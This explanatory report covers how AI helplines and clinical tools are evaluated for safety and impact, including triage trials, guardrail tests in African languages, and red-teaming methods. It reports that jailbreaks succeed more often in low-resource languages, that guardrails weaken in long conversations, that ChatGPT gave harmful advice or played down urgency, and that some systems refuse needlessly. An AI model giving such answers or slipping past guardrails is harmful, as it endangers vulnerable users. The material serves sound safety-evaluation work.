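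Before fine-tuning a recogniser, a team should check whether someone else has already done it. Microsoft's *Paza* project, for example, includes fine-tuned models for six Kenyan languages, which it tested with farmers on everyday phones. It also includes a leaderboard that covers 39 African languages. Moore and colleagues fine-tuned a small recogniser on about 90,000 recordings of the Bible and tested it on speech about adolescent health. Their results are below, next to those of older recognisers built for each language, which they had tested on a different set of 50 health recordings per language.

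| Word error rate | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Older recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 106.6% | 95.1% | 62.2% |
| Dagbani | 99.1% | 88.1% | 56.4% |
| Ewe | 109.3% | 64.8% | 64.0% |

The recordings differ, so the last column is only roughly comparable, but the fine-tuned model seems to be much worse in two of the three languages than what already existed. Moore and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of recordings about health, rather than weak models or limited computing power. That is plausible, since the Bible has little vocabulary for contraception. But they didn't train on any health recordings, so they haven't shown how much these would help. Digital Green's fine-tuning, which used experts' answers to farmers' real questions, is better evidence that relevant data helps.

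Narrowing the scope can be the responsible choice when none of this works. A service whose Fulfulde answers take 16 seconds can offer voice messages instead of calls. If its speech recognition is often wrong, a service can repeat the question back for the farmer to confirm before answering. It can also stick to a few common crops, or pass all questions about pesticide doses to a person. Most AIEP advisers worked in English, Hindi and Swahili, where the technology was good enough, and smaller languages such as Kikuyu and Bhojpuri were much harder to add. Limiting a service to the larger languages leaves out farmers who speak only the smaller ones, and they often have the fewest other places to ask.

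## How are dangerous answers looked for before release?

Fixing a tool's most common faults raises its score, but the score is a poor measure of how often the tool gives an answer that could seriously hurt someone. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, and each conversation got the score of its worst answer. The median was 6 in all four countries, but 21% to 26% of conversations scored 3 or below, the study's threshold for high risk. More than half of the users in each country had at least one high-risk conversation.

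ChatGPT is a general chatbot and no clinician checked the scores, so a helpline's rate of dangerous answers could be very different. But even a much lower rate matters in a large service. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, a service that had given 16 million answers, about as many as FarmerChat, would have given 16,000 dangerous ones with little effect on its average score.

### Listing what could go wrong

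A team first has to write down the harms its own tool could cause. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests asking how each feature could fail, which risks the guardrails don't cover, and what would happen if the guardrails themselves failed. A list might start like this:

| Harm | Imagined example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | A woman reports heavy bleeding, and the helpline tells her to rest | Share of emergencies that the system doesn't escalate |
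| Unsafe dose | A farm adviser recommends ten times the right amount of pesticide | Share of answers about doses that contradict the experts |
| Exposed private data | A helpline tells one user about another's pregnancy | Number of test conversations that reveal private details |
| Biased advice | A tutor gives a girl easier work than a boy who made the same mistakes | Differences between answers when only the person's identity changes |
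| Needless refusal | A helpline won't explain contraception to a 19-year-old | Share of legitimate questions that the system declines |

Testers need paired messages to detect bias because a single answer rarely looks biased on its own. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite an analysis of more than 1.7 million model outputs in which changing only the patient's identity changed the advice on urgency, tests and referrals.

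A few ready-made tests exist, such as a benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues that covers privacy leaks, unfair treatment and needless refusals in health questions, in languages including Swahili and Hausa. But they based it on US government health information, so it won't include many local harms.

Tattle, a civic technology group that works on misinformation and gendered abuse, gives two examples of local harms. It has seen AI bots disclose people's caste, and it has seen users ask bots about determining an unborn baby's sex. Prenatal sex testing is illegal in India because some families abort girls. None of the nonprofits Tattle had worked with had encountered AI-generated fake media in their services, although that risk gets far more attention.

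These examples come from Tattle's account of a safety discussion at the December 2025 meeting in London, where the group tried to define a minimum set of safety evaluations. Tattle compares AI safety to cybersecurity, in which a few good practices deal with most of the risk. It recommends recording inputs and answers, having a second model check each answer against the user's message, and keeping conversations short, because guardrails weaken as conversations get longer. The advice is sensible and takes little work to follow, but it mostly describes design features and sets no pass marks, so a team still has to test whether those features work. A limit on length could cause harm if it cut off a woman who was describing an emergency.

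Failures in real use can also show what belongs on the list. For the ChatGPT study, one author read 128 high-risk conversations and found wrong or harmful advice in 48% of them. In 44%, ChatGPT didn't refer the user to a professional when it should have, or played down the urgency. A team that checked only for false statements would miss many of these failures. Conversations about symptoms or existing conditions were high-risk in 33% to 48% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information, so a safety test should include many questions about symptoms and existing conditions.

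Some failures are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise. For a pregnancy helpline, telling a woman with heavy bleeding to wait would surely be one. The Singapore institute advises teams to name such failures in advance, and to keep fixing and retesting any that occur until they are resolved.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A system's missed-emergency rate is the share of emergencies that it doesn't escalate, or 100% minus its recall. Its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary messages that it escalates.

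Lowering one often raises the other. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, give a real example from Noora Health, a nonprofit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. An AI system flags possible emergencies for the nurses. In the original version, a language model worked from a list of danger signs. The team compared this with a version that gave the model detailed rules written by clinicians, and with one called TRACE, in which the model only picks out symptoms and patient details and ordinary software applies the rules. The test had 427 real messages. These counts follow from the precision and recall that the team reported:

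| Version | Missed emergencies, out of 147 | False alarms, out of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with danger signs | 64 (44%) | 44 (16%) |
| Model with clinicians' rules | 24 (16%) | 87 (31%) |
| TRACE | 28 (19%) | 73 (26%) |

Giving the model the rules caught 40 more emergencies but raised 43 more false alarms. A third of the test messages were emergencies, and the trade-off is worse when emergencies are rarer. Suppose a helpline receives 1,000 messages, only 20 of them emergencies, and the same rates apply. With the danger signs, the system would miss about 9 emergencies and raise 154 false alarms. With the rules, it would miss about 3 and raise 305, which is about 28 more false alarms for each extra emergency caught.

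The rules are therefore better if missing an emergency is more than 28 times as bad as a false alarm, which is probably true for heavy bleeding. But if the nurses can handle only 200 alerts, the new version's 321 could leave a real emergency waiting in the queue, while the old version's 165 would not. To choose between the two versions, a team needs to know how many emergencies to expect and how many alerts its staff can handle.

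The test was too small to show whether TRACE or the model with rules is more accurate. Noora Health chose TRACE because clinicians can see which rule led to each decision. It has run since June 2026, and nurses have marked 17.8% of its alerts as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. Live messages must be easier to sort than the test messages, because the system flagged only 18.7% of them and would have flagged at least 26% at the test's false-alarm rate. But Jagga and colleagues say nurses can make mistakes when they correct the system under time pressure, so some errors probably go unrecorded.

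A system can also recognise an emergency and still underestimate its urgency. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, tested a pregnancy chatbot in India that sorts messages into immediate emergencies, problems that need same-day care, and ordinary questions. They used messages from 150 imagined patients in English, Hindi and Assamese. The chatbot missed 31 of the 270 messages that needed care (11.5%) and raised false alarms on 24 of the other 180 (13.3%).

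It did better on immediate emergencies, missing only 4 of 135, but it rated another 14 as needing care the same day. It therefore didn't recognise that the woman needed help at once in 18 cases, or 13%. A team should count these cases separately, because a woman having a seizure needs help immediately.

### Testing guardrails and the handover to a person

MATRI checks a message before it writes an answer and then checks the answer. The first check produced 103 of the 263 escalations in the test, and the second produced 160. Testing only the first would make the system look far worse than it is. If the second stopped working after an update, most of the escalations could disappear. A team therefore needs to test the checks both separately and together.

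A guardrail can also work as designed and still fail the user. When MATRI detects danger, it sends a reply that experts wrote in advance. These replies were at first only in English, so a woman who wrote in Assamese might have received a warning she couldn't read. The team found this in testing and realized the replies needed to be translated.

Of 781 real questions, 17 triggered a prepared reply, and three experts reviewed all 17. They judged 15 of the decisions correct and two overcautious. But this review couldn't find missed emergencies, because the experts read only the questions that the guardrail had flagged. Teams should also have someone read a sample of the questions that it didn't flag.

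The team can test the handover to a person by sending a realistic emergency message at night and checking whether it reaches a nurse on duty. The woman also needs to know what to do if nobody answers.

Engineers use "functional safety" to mean whether the protective parts of a system still work when something else goes wrong. A helpline team can test this by switching off the document search, delaying a guardrail, or leaving an alert unanswered, and seeing what the user receives. If the emergency check doesn't run, the system should send the message to a person or give an emergency number rather than treat the message as harmless.

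### Safety in other languages

Guardrails that work in English can fail badly in African languages. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, asked 15 models to judge whether a chatbot had followed a set of safety rules. They tested both general language models and "guardian" models made for this kind of check. The table shows F1 scores for six of the models, and the last two columns are averages over ten African languages.

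| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (guardian) | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (guardian) | 95% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardian) | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| PolyGuard (guardian) | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| NeMoGuard (guardian) | 37% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general) | 98% | 83% | 81% |

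Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English, so a team can try that before buying a different guardrail. The researchers used Google Translate to produce the African-language versions and filtered out poor translations, but translation errors may still explain some of the drop.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also found that guardian models did worse than general language models at recognising unsafe requests in ten African languages. For each local situation, the test includes two harmless requests and two harmful ones. For example, one user might ask how to recognise a false rumour about a vaccine, and another might ask for help writing one. A model that refuses everything about vaccines would therefore get half of those requests wrong.

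They also found that models often failed to refuse harmful requests properly because their command of the language was too poor. These replies gave the user no harmful help, but only by accident. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, saw the same thing in Yoruba. They tested six older models with 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Refusal rates were as high as 69% in English but as low as zero in Yoruba, largely because the models hadn't understood the requests.

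A team that counts only harmful answers could mistake a model's failure to understand Yoruba for safety. That protection might disappear when the supplier improves the model's Yoruba. Harmful requests to GPT-4o Mini succeeded 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English, which may be an early sign of this. Any team can copy the method used by Anyanwu and colleagues, who had two native speakers per language mark whether the model understood the request, whether its answer was harmful, and whether it was helpful.

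### Red-teaming

The Center for Global Development's minimum evaluation doesn't include red-teaming, so a small organisation could meet it without looking for failures that its experts hadn't anticipated. Leaving out red-teaming seems like a mistake for a health helpline, especially since finding no failures in a small test proves little. A day of red-teaming by a nurse, a native speaker and an engineer would be a reasonable start.

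Red-teamers test how a tool responds to both hostile and unusual messages. On a helpline, unusual messages may matter more, because frightened or confused people leave out important facts. The team should include someone who knows the subject, someone who knows the users and their language, and ideally someone who didn't build the tool. UbuntuGuard drew on questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. Anyanwu and colleagues took 172 of their requests from existing English collections and wrote the other 228 themselves, because the collections didn't cover enough of the harms that matter in Nigeria.

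The list of harms can guide the choice of cases. Setting a number of attempts for each harm keeps the group from spending the whole day on the most interesting one. For every failure, the team should save the trace and record the type of harm, its severity, and whether the failure recurs when someone repeats the test. Jha and colleagues' experts used a scale from 1 to 4 to rate the worst plausible harm if the user followed the answer, with 4 for a critical risk such as a missed emergency. People should assign these ratings, because AI judges can miss severe errors.

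Each failure becomes a permanent test item. In one of Noora Health's examples, a message reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. TRACE recognised severe hypertension but raised no alarm, because the rule covered only women registered as having high-risk pregnancies. The fix was to extend the rule to all pregnancies. A team with a similar failure should add the message to its regression test, along with rephrased and translated versions. It should also add a message with a normal reading to check whether the new rule is too broad.

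Red-teaming doesn't measure how often users will get a dangerous answer, because testers choose messages that are likely to cause trouble. Finding 12 dangerous answers in 200 attempts doesn't mean that 6% of users will get one. Finding fewer in the next round may only mean that the testers looked less hard.

### Women and other users whom an average can hide

Suppose clinicians judge 95% of a helpline's answers safe. The rate could be 97% for 900 adult women and 77% for 100 pregnant teenagers. The experts at the London meeting therefore wanted evaluations to also measure how well a tool serves its most vulnerable users, according to the Center for Global Development.

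The ChatGPT study found a gap like this in Nigeria, where 27.7% of women's health conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. The other three countries showed no clear difference. Nigerian women asked about a dependant, such as a child, in 11% of their conversations and men in 1%. This may explain part of the gap, because advice that is safe for an adult can be dangerous for a baby. It can't explain all of it, because even if all of those conversations were high-risk, about 19% of women's other conversations would be too. A few very active users may also have affected the figures, so a team should treat the gap as a reason to check its own data by gender, not as an estimate of what it will find.

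Other risks appear only when the evaluator knows something about the user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the judge rescore 5,657 conversations after giving it facts that the users had revealed in earlier ones. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because fasting or lifting heavy weights is fine for most people but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. Giving the judge a list of illnesses may have made it more cautious in general, so the true increase could be smaller.

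Still, a test made of single, anonymous messages can't find this kind of failure. A team could write conversations in which a woman mentions her epilepsy on Monday and asks about a new medicine on Friday. But a tool that remembers health details creates a privacy risk, particularly where families share a phone. For a woman's message about domestic violence, testers should also consider what would happen if her partner read the reply.

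### Precaution or supervised release?

The case for precaution is that serious harm can't be undone and falls mostly on people who have no one else to ask. On this view, a team should find and fix as many dangerous failures as it can before any real user sees the tool.

By contrast, the Center for Global Development argues that early risks are poorly understood and can't all be prevented, so a purely precautionary approach could stifle innovation. It would let teams experiment but require strict safeguards once a threat or harm appears. Real use reveals problems that tests miss, and Noora Health's clinicians have added 48 rules since TRACE went live. Delay also has risks, because people who can't use a specialised helpline may ask a general chatbot instead.

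Waiting for harm to appear means somebody may be hurt before the problem is found. This is more serious when nobody can catch a mistake before the user acts on it. Noora Health's first version missed 44% of the test emergencies, which would be indefensible in a chatbot that advised women directly. But it only assisted nurses, who were handling the messages anyway, so a miss was more likely to delay help than to prevent it. MATRI replies to women itself, and its pilot has weekly safety monitoring. A weekly review can prevent later misses, but it comes too late to help a woman whose bleeding was missed days earlier.

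Early release is easier to defend when a nurse approves every reply. If the AI answers directly, the team should first fix every failure it has listed as unacceptable and arrange for people to check possible emergencies within minutes.

A tool still needs monitoring after release, even if it was tested thoroughly. In the ChatGPT study, the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though it fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Longer conversations may explain part of the rise, because each conversation got the score of its worst answer. Even so, a team can't assume that a newer model will be safer. It should decide before launch what would make it stop the tool from answering. For example, after one confirmed missed emergency, it could send all health questions to nurses until it has found and fixed the cause.

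## Does a system that passes go on to help its users?

A helpline can pass every test of its answers without making its users healthier. Abrol and colleagues still advise funders to ask for results from these model-level tests before requiring an impact evaluation, the playbook's Level 4. They argue that unreliable AI is unlikely to improve anyone's life, and that a team can change and retest an AI tool much faster than a call centre can retrain its staff.

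### Is it right to test the answers first?

The claim about speed and cost is easy to support. At the Rwandan rates, 50 test questions with expert answers cost about $350 in fees. The largest trial described below enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya, and its results came out about a year after enrolment ended, when the model it had tested was long out of date. Some impact evaluations are quicker and cheaper, but few can keep up with weekly changes to a tool's instructions.

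The claim about unreliable answers is less obvious, because a tool that often gives unhelpful advice could still be useful to someone who can ignore it. Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a Nairobi clinic, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the tool's suggestions help her about half the time. One prompted her to listen to a baby's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. But such a tool is useful only if the user can tell good advice from bad. Health workers in a Nigerian study were barely better than chance at this, and a farmer or a pregnant woman would probably find it harder.

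So there is a good case for ruling out bad tools early. But expecting a good tool to help people also assumes that better answers lead to better outcomes.

### Which uncertainty should a team tackle first?

Some teams have good reasons not to start by evaluating the model's answers. Fuletra and You interviewed organisations working in health, social protection, justice and behaviour change for IDinsight in 2026. One of them, RightWalk Foundation, was building an AI agent to help people use a government apprenticeship portal. It didn't start by looking for the most cost-effective model, because it was less sure whether people would use the agent at all. Cliniva, which provides primary health care for women, wanted to extend its in-person support through a WhatsApp chatbot. It built a prototype that worked well enough and took it straight to users. At that stage, it learned more from their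 reactions than it would have from further work on the model.

Fuletra and You call this approach "risk-first". Most of the teams ran some checks on their models at the same time. The interviews show how teams work, but not whether teams that start with users build better tools.

The best order of tests varies by project, because it is cheapest to start with whichever test has the highest chance of ending the project per dollar. Suppose a proper test of the answers costs $5,000 and has a 20% chance of ending the project, while showing a prototype to users costs $2,000 and has a 50% chance of ending it. Testing the answers first costs $6,600 on average ($5,000 plus 80% of $2,000). Showing users the prototype first costs $4,500 on average ($2,000 plus 50% of $5,000).

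This ignores any harm to the people who try the prototype. That harm could range from a wasted afternoon, if the tool gives bad advice about an apprenticeship portal, to death, if the bad advice is about bleeding. A health team can still find out early whether people want its tool, as long as a nurse approves every reply before it goes out.

The Agency Fund and IDinsight also disagree about what should follow the first checks. The Agency Fund describes the four levels as iterative but with a natural progression, so impact comes last. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a cycle in which the team runs an impact evaluation once the answers and the product work and users show early signs of change. The team then compares each new version with the old one in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. It runs another impact evaluation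 when the product, the users or the setting has changed enough.

The dispute is smaller than it sounds, because nobody proposes trialing a tool before an expert has read its answers. A risk-first rule seems best, as long as the risks include harm to users as well as wasted effort.

### When members of the public use a good model

In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, language models did well on medical scenarios by themselves, but members of the public who used the models did not. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. The researchers conclude that current models aren't ready for direct patient care, because benchmarks and simulated conversations fail to predict the problems that arise with real people.

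Participants worked from scenarios rather than their own symptoms, so real patients might do better or worse. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about test questions written by experts, which tend to include details that users leave out.

### Health workers in Nigeria

A trained health worker should be better at describing a case. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano. The study went like this:

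1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it.
3. A doctor independently examined and treated the same patient.
4. Patients with relevant symptoms could have laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.
5. The doctor rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

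This is a registered randomised trial, but it randomised only the order in which doctors read the two plans. It shows whether a doctor who has met the patient thinks the AI improved the plan. Every patient got the doctor's treatment, so the study can't show whether AI assistance makes patients healthier.

The doctors' ratings barely changed. These figures come from about 450 patients, because a software fault had fixed the order of the plans for earlier patients.

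| Doctor's judgement | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| A diagnosis is missing | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| A medicine is missing | 38.3% | 35.8% |
| A medicine is wrong or unnecessary | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | 10.2 |

Only the changes in missing medicines and useless tests are statistically clear, and one of these problems became less common while the other became more common. The laboratory results were also mixed. The AI led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and add 27 anaemia tests, one of which was positive.

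The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that in 95% of encounters the AI had helped them provide better care. A team that relied on user satisfaction would have called the tool a success.

Academic doctors who only read the notes also preferred the revised plans. They reviewed 59 patients the researchers had chosen because the treating doctors' ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot. The academics judged that the revisions cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The treating doctors' ratings of the same patients fell by 4 points, which could be chance.

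Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the treating doctors may have known things about the patients that weren't in the notes. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Like the academics, experts who score a golden dataset see only text, so their scores could overstate how much a tool improves care.

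### Clinical errors and patient outcomes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and responds with a green tick, an optional yellow warning or a red alert that the officer must acknowledge.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to officers with and without the tool. Penda randomly chose which officers in each clinic got it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which visits involved the AI. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions the study reports for its main period.

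| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are worthwhile reductions, although the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI. The effect on patient outcomes was much less clear. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about six in ten patients didn't answer.

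Patients' reports can also be a poor measure of their care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they were satisfied to have been given something.

Part of the improvement in error rates may reflect better record-keeping, because the physicians saw only the notes and AI Consult encouraged officers to write longer ones. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the physicians and employs several of the co-authors, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

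A second study, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, provided some evidence on this question. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 Penda clinics, funded by the Gates Foundation. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was expert-judged treatment failure, such as death or symptoms that didn't resolve.

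| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 17 | 14 |
| Correct decision on antibiotics, patients with fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure, eligible adults | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |

None of these differences is statistically clear. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures with AI, although the raw rate is slightly higher with AI. The 23% is a reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers. The adjusted comparison is fairer because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. However, the 95% interval for the adjusted result runs from a 45% reduction to an 8%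 increase.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations again preferred the AI group's notes. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. In both Kano and Nairobi, experts saw a clear improvement in the notes, but improvement was hard to find in other measures.

The trial could have missed a benefit from AI Consult, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves few failures to prevent. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. By the standard sample-size formula, that is roughly enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%.

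A small effect could still be worthwhile. The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The language model cost four cents per patient, so if the best estimate is right, each failure prevented cost about $8 in model fees, plus staff time and software. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient.

The trial may also have underestimated the benefit. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve. The earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025, four days before the trial began, so unless the officers stayed in the same groups, some of those working without AI in the trial had just spent weeks learning from it.

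At least one AI tool outside medicine has been a clearer success. Abrol and colleagues describe a randomised evaluation of Letrus, a platform that gives students in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo feedback on their essays. Students who used it wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests. This may be partly because Letrus took over repetitive marking, which left teachers more time for individual students. But J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised evaluations, says in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) that completed studies like this are "still scarce" and that technical performance alone can't show whether an intervention improves lives.

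### Where the benefit gets lost

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much incomplete questions matter by replacing the health workers' descriptions of patients with the doctors' and running the model again. Its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the doctors' decisions, but its other advice hardly changed. Missing information therefore explains only a small part of the result in Kano. It probably matters more for a public helpline, where users have no training in what to mention.

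**Users may ignore good advice and follow bad advice.** In Kano, the model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed were improvements by this measure, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. Having a person review AI advice therefore provides little protection unless that person can recognise mistakes.

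In Nairobi, officers at first didn't act on good advice. Early in the rollout, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%, though the intervals overlap and Penda was also improving the instructions.

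An infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen early in the rollout of AI Consult later died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, and these would have counted as correct in a test of the model's answers. But alerts didn't always appear on the screen at that stage, and Korom and colleagues can't say whether the officer saw these ones.

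Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. In the rollout, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, which adds more than an hour of work to a day with 20 patients. (In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.) Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late.

A tool's advice may not help patients if the drugs, tests or services they need are unavailable. Penda had to stop AI Consult from asking for tests its clinics couldn't do, and officers asked for advice that took account of locally available drugs. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* gives the example of a tool that helps midwives spot high-risk pregnancies. Even if the midwife uses it perfectly, the woman still needs transport and a hospital with room for her.

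IDinsight compares this with the history of oral rehydration solution, a mixture of salt, sugar and water that treats dehydration from diarrhoea. The mixture worked, but clinicians preferred drips, mothers wanted something that stopped the diarrhoea, and distribution was weak. It succeeded after programmes trained mothers and community health workers to mix it themselves.

These losses limit what better answers can achieve. Suppose a helpline gives the right advice to 90% of women who need a medicine, 60% of those women try to follow it, and 50% of those who try can get the medicine. Only 27% of the women who need the medicine end up with the right treatment. Improving the advice from 90% to 95% would raise this to 28.5%, while raising the share who can get the medicine from 50% to 70% would raise it to about 38%.

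### Using live experience to improve the tests

Penda used a "shadow mode" to connect tests with real use. For officers without access, AI Consult ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A team can also do this before a tool's first launch.

User complaints after launch are a good source of test questions. One Penda officer reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. That case belongs in the golden dataset, with "no alert" as the ideal response. When a user overrides the AI, an expert should decide whether the user was right before anyone changes the tool.

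Users' praise is less informative. Officers rated about an eighth of AI Consult's responses and gave 94.5% of those a thumbs-up, but the Kano health workers were just as positive about advice that barely improved their plans.

A team could test how the tool handles incomplete questions by giving 30 potential users a short description of a problem, asking them to get help from the tool, and saving what they write. If the tool is right 90% of the time on the experts' versions of the questions and 60% on the users' versions, it probably needs to ask better follow-up questions.

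Live data can also show whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. Korom and colleagues compared AI Consult's final colour with physicians' ratings and found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended in red, 35% in yellow and 21% in green, so the colour was related to the quality of the diagnosis. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colour did not indicate whether the officer had chosen the right ones. A team that found this should rewrite its criteria for the choice of tests.

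Long-term outcomes are harder to predict. The Center for Global Development says that no single measure from the lower levels can predict them reliably, and suggests combining several measures of product use and user behaviour into one index. IDinsight adds that a team should check such stand-ins against real outcomes during an impact evaluation, and then use them to compare later versions. If a new version does much worse than the version in the trial on the same model-level test questions, the team should no longer rely on the trial's result.

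### What funders can ask for

Abrol and colleagues recommend that funders match their requirements to a product's stage and avoid asking for impact evaluations too early. The table combines this advice with the playbook's minimum standards and IDinsight's suggestions.

| Stage | Reasonable to ask for | Too early to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A list of unacceptable failures, an expert's review of 30 to 50 answers, and signs that people want the tool | Figures on long-term use |
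| Pilot | Results against agreed pass marks, including unsafe answers, and the numbers of people who use the tool once and who return | Proof that lives have improved |
| Stable service | A measure of what users do, with some checking outside the app, an early warning of harm, and a process evaluation | Effects on rare outcomes such as deaths |
| Before a large expansion | An impact evaluation with a comparison group, a fixed or carefully recorded version, and full costs | |

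A process evaluation checks whether everyone involved, including people who don't use the tool, is doing what the plan requires. IDinsight wants satisfactory results from it before any impact evaluation begins. That seems right for a tool like the midwives', because the results of a trial in a district with no ambulances would mostly reflect the lack of ambulances.

Funders should also pay for what they require, including expert review, which the organisations interviewed by Fuletra and You considered unavoidable. Many small teams can't run a trial lasting years. Nearly 10,000 patients weren't enough to settle the question at Penda, so a nonprofit with 2,000 users can't be expected to show that it prevents deaths. Funders could share the cost of one large trial, or choose an outcome common enough to measure, such as whether women with danger signs reach a clinic within a day.

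According to the Center for Global Development, donors are pushing for common measures. These would make grantees easier to compare, but once funding depends on a score, teams have a reason to tune their tools to the test. A funder could reduce this incentive by having an independent party keep part of the test secret.

What a tool is compared with matters as much as its score. The Center for Global Development points out that, without an AI tool, people may have a static chatbot, a human teacher or a paper-based process rather than nothing. An AI farm adviser that raises yields compared with no advice might do no better than a radio programme that costs less per farmer.
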